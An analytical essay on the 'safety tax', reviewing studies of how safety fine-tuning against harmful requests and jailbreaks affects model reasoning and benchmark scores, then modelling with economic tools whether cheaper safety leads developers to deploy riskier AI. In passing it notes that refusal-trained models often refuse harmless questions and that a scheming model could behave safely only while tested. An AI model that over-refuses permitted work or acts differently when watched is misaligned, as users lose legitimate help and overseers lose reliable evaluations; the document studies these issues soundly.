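At 120°, the developer can have 0.87 of safety without losing any capability, but getting the remaining 0.13 requires giving up 0.5 of capability. Because the frontier curves outward here, giving up the first 0.25 of capability adds about 0.10 of safety, and the next 0.25 adds less than 0.04.

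At 60°, safety and capability don't conflict until the developer has all the safety it can get. Moving straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and 0.5 of capability, while holding capability fixed gains only 0.87 of safety, so this "free" gain understates what is available. A developer that cares only about capability and moves straight towards it still gains 0.5 of safety at 60°, but loses 0.5 at 120°. The tax rate, τ, is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a developer that knew only τ couldn't tell whether safety training would help or hurt its product.

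Young misinterprets the formula for angles near 0°, where safety and capability point almost the same way. The paper describes this as the hard case, in which safety has "nearly one-to-one capability cost", but according to the formula, ΔS equals ΔC at 0°, so the two rise together. The description fits an angle near 180°, or a "safety direction" that actually points towards danger. One of the paper's corollaries does allow for a negative tax, so the error is in the interpretation and doesn't affect the equation.

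*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that keeps the sign. It compares two gradients, the directions in which small changes to a model's parameters most quickly improve safety and reasoning respectively. A small training step towards safety changes reasoning by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. If both gradients have length 1 and the angle between them is 60°, the inner product is 0.5 and the step also improves reasoning. At 120° the inner product is −0.5 and the step harms reasoning. The method leaves the safety step unchanged in the first case. In the second, it removes only the part that would harm reasoning, which leaves a step of length 0.87, the same number as in Young's formula.

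Sun and colleagues say that this eliminates the safety tax, and report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, because it leaves out errors proportional to the square of the step size, which can add up over many steps, and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

Young didn't test the geometric theory experimentally. It depends on safety and capability being straight directions, and it holds only for small changes to the model. It describes average behavior, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against deliberate attacks. It can't show whether a chosen safety direction is the right one. Young argues that several earlier findings fit the theory, but concedes that any geometric model based on an angle would fit them about as well.

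### What safety training costs in practice

Experimenters can't measure safety by counting catastrophes, so in the studies below "safety" means how a model responds to harmful requests, and "performance" means its scores on ability tests.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained InstructGPT, measured the alignment tax by comparing a model's scores on standard language tests before and after RLHF. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, did the same with a 3-billion-parameter model. As training went on and the model's answers earned higher ratings, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Its scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so early in training they improved along with the ratings. The researchers tried several ways of limiting the losses, including stopping early and penalizing large changes to the model.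 Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF gave the best combinations of ratings and test scores in nearly all cases. Averaging only the lower layers, which handle more basic features of language, improved both. The ratings covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so they only partly measured safety.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, raised the question again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses contained a short fixed thought and a refusal, and another contained long reasoning. They then asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and gave it three maths and science tests.

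| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Cutting harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8% lowered the reasoning score by 7.1 points, and the further cut to 0.8% lowered it by another 23.8. Per point of harm removed, the second cut reduced reasoning more than three times as much. This looks like a bowed-out frontier with no flat stretch. However, the two results come from different training data, and neither is necessarily the best achievable. With another reasoning model, the long-reasoning data lowered the score on one science test from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so that developer would have done better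 on both measures without safety training.

Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage if it resembles what the model would have written itself. The long reasoning in their safety data came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science test after training on it, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A later paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off, so length itself may not protect reasoning. Training was quick either way, taking 15 minutes on eight processors with long reasoning and 10 with short refusals. Young cites Huang and colleagues' study as evidence that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but the study's main results cover only reasoning.

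Much of that steep loss now looks avoidable. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three smaller reasoning models on the same kind of short refusals, but changed far less of each model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's parameters and learns a compact correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smallest such correction is built from one column and one row, which is 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. This was enough to make the models about as safe as full training did, while keeping their reasoning close to the original. Reasoning improved in the 7-billion-parameter model and got slightly worse on some tests in the other two. Full training on the same data was therefore well inside the frontier.

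Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing harmful requests requires changes in only a few directions inside a model, while reasoning uses many. Full training changes dozens of directions and disturbs reasoning for no benefit. If so, LoRA should do worse on ordinary chat models, whose ability to follow instructions uses fewer directions, and they found that it did.

Mou and colleagues had more success with chat models. They trained three of them, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They compared full training with LoRA, and training on examples of refusals with training on pairs of answers, from which the model learns to prefer the safe one. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

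| Safety training | Successful jailbreaks | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 71.2% |
| LoRA, pairs of answers | 29.4% | 71.6% |
| LoRA, refusals | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Full, refusals mixed with ordinary examples | 16.3% | 61.4% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 60.4% |

Of these results, this one looks most like a flat stretch of the frontier. Removing the first quarter of the jailbreaks didn't lower the maths score, and removing most of the others lowered it by about 1 point. Removing the last 8% lowered it by nearly 10 points. The mixed training was worse than LoRA with refusals on both safety and maths, so a developer using it could have improved both by switching.

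Results for the other models show that the loss in performance depends heavily on the starting model. LoRA with refusals lowered the scores of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by less than 2% on every test. It lowered the score of a model from the French company Mistral by 5% on a conversation test and 6% on a general-knowledge test, while its maths score improved from a very low base. Young describes the losses in this study as "within 1%", which understates them. Full training on refusals alone cut both models' general-knowledge scores from over 50% to under 10%, and the researchers found that models trained this way often refused harmless questions.

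Small losses can also build up. When Mou and colleagues gave the Llama model three rounds of LoRA training against successive types of jailbreak, the jailbreak success rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5%. The model's conversation score was down 0.5% after the first round and 3.6% after the third. A developer that checked each round separately might have considered each loss negligible.

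Niu and colleagues protect a model's abilities more directly. They feed it 1,000 ordinary examples of common-sense questions, maths and code, and record the patterns these produce inside the model. They then let safety training change only how the model handles patterns that the ordinary examples don't use, which mathematicians call the null space. If K stands for the recorded patterns, W for a layer's parameters and Δ for the change to those parameters, the condition is ΔK = 0. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer produces exactly the same output for the ordinary examples as before.

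On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.5% to 0.2% for a Llama model and from 13.8% to 0.5% for a Qwen model. Most ability scores moved by less than a point. The largest drop was in the Llama model's instruction-following score, from 96.2% to 93.2%, and some maths scores rose. Young says that the exceptions were in maths and coding, which doesn't match these results.

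Real models have few completely unused patterns, so Niu and colleagues have to decide how little use counts as none. A looser standard made their models safer but less capable, and a stricter one did the opposite. Recording 2,000 examples instead of 500 also preserved more of the models' ability but left less room to improve safety. The trade-off therefore remains, but a developer now reaches it at a much higher level of safety. The method also blocks changes that would improve general abilities, so it can't use a case like the one at 60° in Young's geometry.

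Trade-offs can appear without retraining. Users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can switch the chain of thought on or off. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The difference was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the increase.

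Reviews of this research differ on whether to assume that safety training reduces performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and says that a slight loss remains even with the remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The second position fits the results better, because the size of the tax varies so much with the method. But "no detectable loss" is more accurate than "no loss". In the null-space experiment, the Llama model's score on one maths test rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, but the margin of error was over 1 point.

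It is unclear whether the flat stretch will get longer as models grow. Young predicts that part of the tax will shrink because larger models have more room to keep unrelated abilities apart. Another part should remain wherever an ability and a danger rely on the same skill, as with persuasive and manipulative writing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects mixed evidence. RLHF raised the general test scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but lowered those of smaller ones. In model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, however, resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size. The paper proposes measuring the effort needed to hold a given risk at a fixed level as models become more capable. If that effort grows faster than capability, safety measures that don't reduce performance today will eventually reduce it substantially.

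### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments estimates s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The rate of harmful answers can fall greatly while s barely changes. Suppose an attacker needs only one dangerous answer and can make 1,000 attempts, each with an independent chance of success. At the Llama model's starting rate of 7.5%, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. At 0.18%, the rate after null-space training, the chance is still about 83%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally dangerous, but the example shows how an attacker could remain likely to succeed even if the frontier is flat when safety is measured by test scores.

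Tests of refusal also cover only one route to catastrophe, in which a person asks a model for help with something harmful. They don't measure the risk that a model pursues its own aims, and a scheming model would have a reason to refuse harmful requests while being tested. Some studies also leave out part of the first route. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, reasoning that stopping them usually takes other defenses, such as separate programs that screen requests. Those defenses have their own drawbacks, which would have to be counted before anyone could say the resulting safety was achieved without reducing performance.

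Performance measures are incomplete too. Scores in maths and coding don't include the value of a faster reply or the cost of staff, and a test in English can miss losses in other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) sets out to compare the performance lost to safety across languages, using four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers made a less safe version by removing the internal direction that controls refusals. Comparing the two versions measures only the loss from refusing, so it would miss, for example, the delay from having a person approve an agent's actions.

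## What happens to chosen safety when safety becomes cheaper?

An advance can move the frontier outward in several ways, so we can't tell from the outward shift alone whether a developer will choose more safety.

The arithmetic is simplest on a straight frontier, p = 1 − s, where each added unit of safety s reduces performance p by one unit. A developer that maximizes expected value, s × p, chooses s = 0.5 and p = 0.5. Now suppose one of three advances occurs.

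A cheaper-safety shift lowers the performance given up per unit of safety, here from 1 to 0.8, so the frontier changes from p = 1 − s to p = 1 − 0.8s. A developer with no safety gains nothing from this shift unless it chooses to become safer. A cheaper-performance shift raises the performance attainable at each level of safety by the same proportion, here a quarter, so the frontier becomes p = 1.25(1 − s). A pure income gain adds the same amount of performance at every level of safety, as in p = 1.2 − s, and doesn't change the performance given up per unit of safety.

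| Advance | New frontier | Safety chosen | Performance chosen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 1 − s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheaper-safety shift | p = 1 − 0.8s | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Cheaper-performance shift | p = 1.25(1 − s) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| Pure income gain | p = 1.2 − s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The cheaper-safety shift raises only the safety a developer chooses, and the cheaper-performance shift raises only the performance it chooses. This would be hard to predict from what engineers could build. At p = 0.5, the highest achievable safety rises from s = 0.5 to 0.625 after the cheaper-safety shift and to 0.6 after the cheaper-performance shift, so both look like safety progress of nearly the same size. But after the cheaper-performance shift, a developer gives up 1.25 units of performance for each unit of safety it adds, up from 1.

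Both shifts give the developer an expected value of 0.3125, so it has no reason of its own to pay for research that makes safety cheaper rather than research that makes performance cheaper. A charity or government that wants safer systems has a reason to fund the research that makes safety cheaper.

### Income and substitution effects

An advance changes how much performance a developer must give up for more safety, and it also makes the developer better off. Economists call the response to the new trade-off alone the substitution effect, and the response to being able to have more of both the income effect. To separate them, they imagine that the trade-off changes but the developer loses just enough income to be as satisfied as before.

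Before the advance, the developer's satisfaction, s × p, was 0.25. Afterward, each extra unit of safety means giving up 0.8 units of performance. A developer that maximizes s × p is willing to give up p/s units of performance per unit of safety, so on any straight frontier with this trade-off it picks the point where p = 0.8s. Keeping satisfaction at 0.25 then requires 0.8s² = 0.25, which gives s ≈ 0.559 and p ≈ 0.447. The new trade-off alone therefore raises s by 0.059, from 0.5. This point lies on a hypothetical frontier, p = 0.894 − 0.8s, which is 0.106 below the real one. Moving to the real frontier raises s to 0.625, so the income effect adds another 0.066.

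Applying the same steps to the cheaper-performance shift gives 1.25s² = 0.25, so s ≈ 0.447. Each unit of safety now requires giving up more performance, which lowers s by 0.053, and the income effect raises s by the same amount.

| Advance | Substitution effect on s | Income effect on s | Total change in s | Total change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper-safety shift | +0.059 | +0.066 | +0.125 | 0 |
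| Cheaper-performance shift | −0.053 | +0.053 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Pure income gain | 0 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 |

The exact cancellation is specific to preferences that multiply the two goods together. A worked problem in an economics textbook, Macmillan's *Appendix Introduction*, shows the same cancellation when a price rises. A man with $20 to spend on burgers and fries has preferences of this kind. When the price of a burger rises from $5 to $10, he buys one burger instead of two but still buys five portions of fries, because the substitution effect adds about two portions and the income effect removes about two.

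Nobody observes the income and substitution effects separately. Macmillan's *Decomposing Consumer Responses to Price Changes into Income and Substitution Effects* describes the split as an artificial tool for analysis. The size of each effect also depends on how we adjust income. If we take away just enough income to keep the old combination of goods affordable, rather than to keep satisfaction at its old level, each effect of the cheaper-safety shift on s is 0.0625, and the total is still 0.125.

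The split helps predict how responses will differ between developers. As Macmillan explains, the income effect of a price cut is larger for people who were already buying a lot of the good, and somebody who buys no pest control is no richer when pest control gets cheaper. After the cheaper-safety shift, a developer that stays at s = 0.9 gains 0.18 of performance, while one at s = 0.1 gains only 0.02. Careless developers therefore get almost no income effect from cheaper safety, and will add safety only if having to give up less performance for it persuades them to. The cheaper-performance shift favors them instead, adding 0.225 to performance at s = 0.1 and 0.025 at s = 0.9.

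### Carrots and potatoes

*Notes on risk compensation* also uses the shopper to explain the effect of a safety advance, with carrots standing for performance and potatoes for safety. Suppose the government pays for better carrot farming, so that the land and labor that used to grow one carrot now grow 1.2. Carrots get cheaper, and the shopper probably won't buy fewer of them, but she might buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number.

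When carrots become cheaper, a cook who finds carrots and potatoes much the same will replace potatoes with carrots. Economists call such goods close substitutes. If she instead likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in her stew, the two goods are strong complements, and she will spend part of what she saves on potatoes.

We can apply the same idea to developers by changing the formula for their preferences. Before the advance, every developer in the table below chooses s = 0.5, except the one that treats safety and performance as perfect substitutes. That developer likes all points on p = 1 − s equally.

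| What the developer maximizes | Safety after cheaper-safety shift | Safety after cheaper-performance shift | Safety after pure income gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + p (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 0 | Any level |
| √s + √p (close substitutes) | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| s × p | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| −(1/s + 1/p) (strong complements) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The smaller of s and p (perfect complements) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

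A developer that treats safety and performance as perfect complements always wants s and p to be equal, so prices don't affect the ratio it chooses. There is therefore no substitution effect, and it makes no difference which good an advance makes cheaper. This matters more the more readily a developer substitutes one good for the other. When the two are close substitutes, the shift that makes performance cheaper lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.44.

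Developers may treat safety and performance as closer substitutes than the formula s × p suggests, for example when the fallback value k is positive. A developer that maximizes s × p also behaves almost like one that maximizes s + p when the available systems span a narrow range. If s and p both lie between 0.95 and 1, the amount of performance the developer will give up per unit of safety, p/s, is always between about 0.95 and 1.05. On a straight stretch of frontier, it will therefore choose the safest system if each unit of safety requires giving up 0.8 units of performance, and the least safe system if it requires giving up 1.25.

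### Which goods does safety research make cheaper?

In Trammell's main model, safety research makes performance cheaper rather than safety. The model's formula is s = e^(−p/S), where s is safety, p is performance and S is the amount of safety work done so far. If S doubles, a developer can double p and keep the same s, so the advance multiplies attainable performance by the same factor at every level of safety. With no fallback value, the developer chooses p = S, which makes s = 1/e, or about 0.37, however much safety work there is. Trammell compares this kind of safety work to better carrot farming, which a government should fund if it wants people to have more carrots.

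Other formulas give the same pattern. For example, if s = 1 − p²/S, the developer chooses s = 2/3 whatever the value of S. Trammell says that the results also hold for s = S/(p + S), which does have the required proportional property. But that frontier bows in too sharply for a moderate level of safety to be best. Expected value is S × (1 − s), so the developer always gains by taking more risk. A proportional advance leaves chosen safety unchanged only if the developer's best choice was already between the two extremes.

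Trammell also gives a more general reason to expect safety research to reduce how much safety developers give up when they increase performance. Safety is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If a system that does almost nothing is already completely safe, research can't make it safer, so the improvement must on average be larger for systems that do more.

The cheaper-safety shift above runs into this limit. It raises the highest attainable safety by only 0.025 at p = 0.9 (from 0.1 to 0.125), by 0.125 at p = 0.5, and by 0.2 at p = 0.2, where the system becomes completely safe. The gain then shrinks as performance falls further, to 0.1 at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0. An advance can therefore act like cheaper safety over most of the frontier, including the part where the developer is choosing, but not all the way down to zero performance. The cheaper-performance shift instead raises attainable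 safety more at high performance, by 0.18 at p = 0.9 compared with only 0.04 at p = 0.2.

Trammell therefore recommends work that greatly improves the safety of the moderately capable system a developer was going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for the more capable system it was holding back. A better method for checking routine email agents might qualify. A method that works best on agents with control of a company's bank accounts might instead persuade the company to deploy those agents. However, many people may already be working on the systems closest to release, and a developer may do less safety work itself if it gets outside help. Trammell accepts that, for these reasons, work on the most capable systems could be the better choice.

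Cheaper computing raises the same issue, since developers can use it for safety or performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model of competing developers, its effect on safety depends on whether performance or safety grows faster with computing. Suppose performance grows in proportion to the computing devoted to it, while the odds of avoiding disaster grow with the square root of the computing devoted to safety. Four times as much computing then quadruples the best attainable performance but only doubles the best attainable odds, so the frontier stretches further towards performance.

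Null-space training reduces the safety tax, which is the ability a model loses when it is made safer. It leaves the original model as it was, so the frontier stays fixed at the end with no safety and gets flatter from there, as in the cheaper-safety shift.

An advance can also leave both ends of the frontier fixed. For example, if the firm that reviews its agents' actions ranks them by danger instead of picking them at random, its frontier changes from p = 1 − s to p = 1 − s². If it maximizes s × p, it now reviews a third of the actions instead of half. Safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.58 and performance from 0.5 to about 0.67, so most of the gain goes to performance.

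### Why a curved frontier needs a tangent line

To split that response into its two effects, we need to know how much performance the firm now gives up per extra unit of safety. On p = 1 − s², this rate is 2s, which rises from near zero for the first units of safety to near 2 for the last. We use the rate at the point the firm chooses, which is about 1.155.

The tangent at that point, the straight line that just touches the frontier there, is p = 1.333 − 1.155s. The firm would choose the same point if it faced this line instead of the real frontier, so we can apply the earlier method to the line. Keeping the firm at its old satisfaction of 0.25 gives 1.155s² = 0.25, or s ≈ 0.465. The substitution effect is therefore −0.035 and the income effect is +0.112. The substitution effect is negative because, at the point the firm chooses, a little more safety requires giving up more performance than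 it did before, even though the first units of safety now require giving up almost none.

The line's starting height, 1.333, is higher than the performance of any system the firm can build. Research on taxes uses a similar quantity. When tax rates differ across income brackets, a person's budget is not a straight line. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) replaces this budget with a straight line near the person's choice, and calls the adjusted income "virtual income". This is the income that would lead the person to make the same choice on a straight budget, although nobody actually receives it.

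The tangent is less reliable for predicting where a developer will go. Suppose the firm gets the tool described earlier, which provides the same safety with half as many reviews. The frontier becomes p = 1 − s²/2. If the firm stayed at s = 0.58, it would have p ≈ 0.83, and extra safety would reduce performance by about 0.58 per unit. The tangent at that point gives a prediction of s ≈ 1.01, which is impossible. The firm actually chooses s ≈ 0.82 and p ≈ 0.67. It still reviews a third of the actions and takes the whole gain as safety. The prediction is too high because the tangent has a constant slope, while the performance lost per unit of safety rises from 0.58 to 0.82 as the firm moves.

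Blomquist and Simula (2019), in *Marginal deadweight loss when the income tax is nonlinear*, study the same error in estimates of the harm taxes do by discouraging people from earning. They find that the curvature of the tax system affects the result in the same way as the curvature of people's preferences. As people start to adjust, the price they face changes, so a smaller adjustment is enough. In an example from an earlier version, *Marginal Deadweight Loss with Nonlinear Budget Sets* (2015), the two curvatures are equal, and treating the budget as a straight line doubles the estimated response to a tax rise.

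For a developer that maximizes s × p, we can write the result as a formula. Suppose the marginal cost of safety falls slightly, while performance at the current level of safety stays the same. Then

change in s ≈ (fall in marginal cost) / (2p/s² − F″).

The term 2p/s² is the curvature of the developer's preferences, and −F″ measures how sharply the frontier bows out. On p = 1 − s² at s ≈ 0.58, these are 4 and 2. If the performance given up per extra unit of safety falls by 0.06, s rises by 0.06/(4 + 2), or 0.01. Using the tangent in place of the frontier leaves out the frontier's curvature and gives 0.06/4, or 0.015, which is 50% too high. If the frontier bows in, F″ is positive and the tangent underestimates the response.

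The tangent also can't show whether a distant point is better, which is possible if the frontier bows inward. Blomquist (1989) concludes in *Comparative Statics for Utility Maximization Models with Nonlinear Budget Constraints* that demand under curved budget constraints resembles demand under straight ones in some respects but differs substantially in others.

### What an advance does at a kink

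A frontier has no single tangent at a kink, because many lines with different slopes touch it there without crossing it. Tax research usually leaves out people at the kinks, and *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* does the same. That would be a poor way to study the firm with 1,000 actions to review, because its frontier has sharp kinks and developers with very different priorities choose to operate at them.

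Suppose a new tool halves the throughput lost to each review. The throughput lost for each percentage point of harm removed then falls from about 0.008 points to 0.004 in the riskiest group of 10 actions, from 0.15 to 0.075 in the next 90, and from 4.5 to 2.25 in the last 900.

The effect on safety depends on the most throughput the developer will give up to remove a point of harm.

| Most throughput given up per point of harm | Actions reviewed before | Actions reviewed after | Throughput lost before | Throughput lost after |
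|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 10 | 100 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 points | 100 | 100 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 points | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 25% |

The developer that will give up at most 0.2 points still reviews 100 actions. Reviewing the last group would still far exceed its limit, so it keeps all the throughput that the tool saves. Someone who measured only safety would conclude that the tool had no effect. The same is true for every developer whose limit is between 0.15 and 2.25 points, a fifteenfold range.

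The developer that will give up as many as 3 points instead goes from reviewing 100 actions to reviewing all 1,000, which removes the last 10% of the harm. Its throughput falls from 95% to 75%, even though each review now reduces throughput by less.

At a kink, an advance can therefore leave chosen safety unchanged or make it jump. For the developer with a limit of 3 points, cutting the performance loss from reviews by 30% would change nothing, because reviewing the last group would still lose 3.15 points. A 35% cut would reduce that loss to about 2.9 points, and the developer would review everything. The developer with a limit of 0.2 points would need a cut of about 96% to review everything.

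The firm that maximizes expected value also jumps to a higher level of safety. It originally chose 10 reviews, with s = 0.96. When each review reduces performance by half as much, the firm chooses 100 reviews, which raises s to 0.99 and lowers performance from 0.995 to 0.975.

Real responses may be less abrupt. Blomquist and Simula argue that people make mistakes and can't set their incomes exactly, so on average they respond to tax brackets as if the tax rate rose smoothly. A firm's frontier would also have rounder elbows if the firm couldn't rank its agents' actions precisely, because some of its first 100 reviews would go to harmless actions and some dangerous ones would be left for later.

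Differences between firms also make the total number of reviews change more gradually as the cost falls. Suppose many such firms have limits spread evenly between 0 and 5 points. At the original cost, the 10% of firms with limits above 4.5 review everything. When the cost halves, the threshold falls to 2.25 and the share rises to 55%. If the cost fell gradually, the share would rise steadily, even though each firm that changed would jump from 100 reviews to 1,000.

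## Can a safety advance make the chosen system riskier?

Suppose a developer can deploy a modest system with performance p = 1 and safety s = 0.90, or an ambitious one with p = 1.3 and s = 0.65. If it maximizes expected value, s × p, it deploys the modest system, which has an expected value of 0.90, compared with 0.845 for the ambitious one. Researchers then raise the ambitious system's safety to 0.75, which raises its expected value to 0.975. The developer now deploys the ambitious system, so the safety of the deployed system falls from 0.90 to 0.75, although neither system has become more dangerous. If the researchers had raised only the modest system's safety, say to 0.95, the developer would have kept that system and the safety of the deployed system would have risen.

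An advance can have this effect even if it helps both systems equally. Suppose it cuts the risk of each by a fifth, so the modest system has s = 0.92 and the ambitious one has s = 0.72. The ambitious system now scores 0.936, and the developer chooses it. In this example, a cut of less than about 15% raises chosen safety slightly, because the developer stays with the modest system. A cut of between 15% and 71% lowers chosen safety. A larger cut raises it again, because the ambitious system is then safer than the modest one was before the advance.

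### A developer with many systems to choose from

*Notes on risk compensation*, which Trammell posted in May 2024, models a single developer that can choose any level of performance, p. As before, safety is s = e^(−p/S), where S is the amount of safety work, and the developer maximizes s × (p + k), where k is the fallback value. People outside the company do all the safety work, and the developer then chooses p. This rules out "crowding out", in which a developer does less safety work because others are doing more, so any fall in safety comes from the developer's choice of a more capable system.

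Raising p by one small unit increases the payoff from a safe deployment by a proportion 1/(p + k) and reduces the probability of safety by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where these are equal, at

p = S − k.

If S is less than k, the developer chooses p = 0. Otherwise, it chooses p = S − k, which gives a safety level of s = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

| Safety work S | Safety chosen if k = −1 | Safety chosen if k = 0 | Safety chosen if k = 1 |
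|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

With k = 0, safety s stays at 0.37. With k = 1, doubling safety work S from 2 to 4 makes the developer double p + k from 2 to 4, so performance p triples from 1 to 3. Because performance grows faster than safety work, s falls from 0.61 to 0.47. With a positive k, the substitution effect outweighs the income effect. With k = −1, p less than doubles, from 3 to 5, so s rises from 0.22 to 0.29.

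A negative k means that the developer would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without AI. Trammell considers a positive k more typical. One reader objected that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, which the formula seems to rule out. Trammell replied that p = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. k then measures how much better it is to have only completely safe AI than to suffer a catastrophe, which makes a positive k even more plausible.

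Aviation is a familiar example of the fall from complete safety. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a similar example as a reason for hope. If people couldn't build reliable planes, we would expect them to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes, and such caution becomes more likely as the stakes rise. In the model, people who stop flying correspond to the developer with S below k, which deploys nothing risky. Some safety work then makes deployment attractive to that developer while it is still risky.

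A developer with a positive k is still safer than one with k = 0 at every level of S in the table. Its safety falls towards 37% but never reaches it. Developers with more to lose are therefore still preferable for safety, even though safety work has a worse effect on them.

Chosen safety can fall as S rises whether the frontier bows in or out. The formula for safety can be rewritten as p = −S × ln s, which gives a bowed-in frontier. The formula s = 1 − p²/S gives one that bows out, and the best choice with k = 1 is then p = (√(1 + 3S) − 1)/3. Chosen safety is 0.89 at S = 1, 0.80 at S = 5 and 0.75 at S = 16, and it keeps falling towards 2/3, the level chosen with k = 0. Safety falls less than on the bowed-in frontier, where it drops from 1 towards 0.37.

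### What a performance ceiling changes

So far, the developer could always get more value by taking more risk. In reality, more capable systems also cost more to build and run, so even a developer with no safety worries would stop somewhere. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on p. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 4, the developer makes these choices:

| Safety work S | Performance chosen | Safety chosen |
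|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.90 |

The chosen system's safety, s, falls until performance reaches the ceiling at S = 5. After that, the developer gains nothing from more risk, so further safety work raises s. But s does not return to 0.61, its level at S = 2, until S = 8.

Trammell expects this U shape to be typical when k is positive and performance has a limit. Aviation seems to fit, since flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a little money and the few minutes spent on safety instructions. So once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

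Where a developer is on the U depends on its priorities. Suppose S rises from 5 to 7, with the ceiling still at 4. A careless developer with k = 0 is already at the ceiling, so its safety rises from 0.45 to 0.56. A careful one with k = 3 starts at p = 2 and uses the advance to move up to the ceiling, so its safety falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* also finds, in a model with competing firms, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies aren't safety-conscious. For companies far from the ceiling, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are guaranteed to raise safety.

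Trammell finds the abrupt change at the ceiling implausible, because making planes 1% safer would surely make pilots a little more careless or lead people to fly a little more. A smoother model separates capability, c, from its value to the developer. Suppose performance is p = 2c − c²/4, which flattens to a peak of 4 at c = 4, and safety is s = e^(−c/S). With k = 1, chosen safety is 1 at S = 0.5, 0.58 at S = 2, 0.74 at S = 10 and 0.91 at S = 40. As S rises from 10 to 40, the developer still raises c from about 3.0 to 3.8, but this cancels less than a tenth of the safety it would have gained by leaving c unchanged.

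In one of Trammell's thought experiments, distance from the ceiling also matters for drugs. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger puts people off using it. Users apparently enjoy heroin more, so if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people. The example leaves out the separate effects of law and stigma, although Trammell notes that these exist largely because heroin is so dangerous.

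### Does safety work usually make performance cheaper?

Safety research makes the chosen system less safe only if it mainly reduces how much safety a developer must give up for more performance. Trammell gives a general argument that it does this over some range of systems. A system with zero performance is already completely safe, so research can't improve it, and the gain in safety must on average grow as performance rises from zero. Where the gain grows, moving to a more capable system sacrifices less safety than before, and a developer with a positive k responds by accepting less safety.

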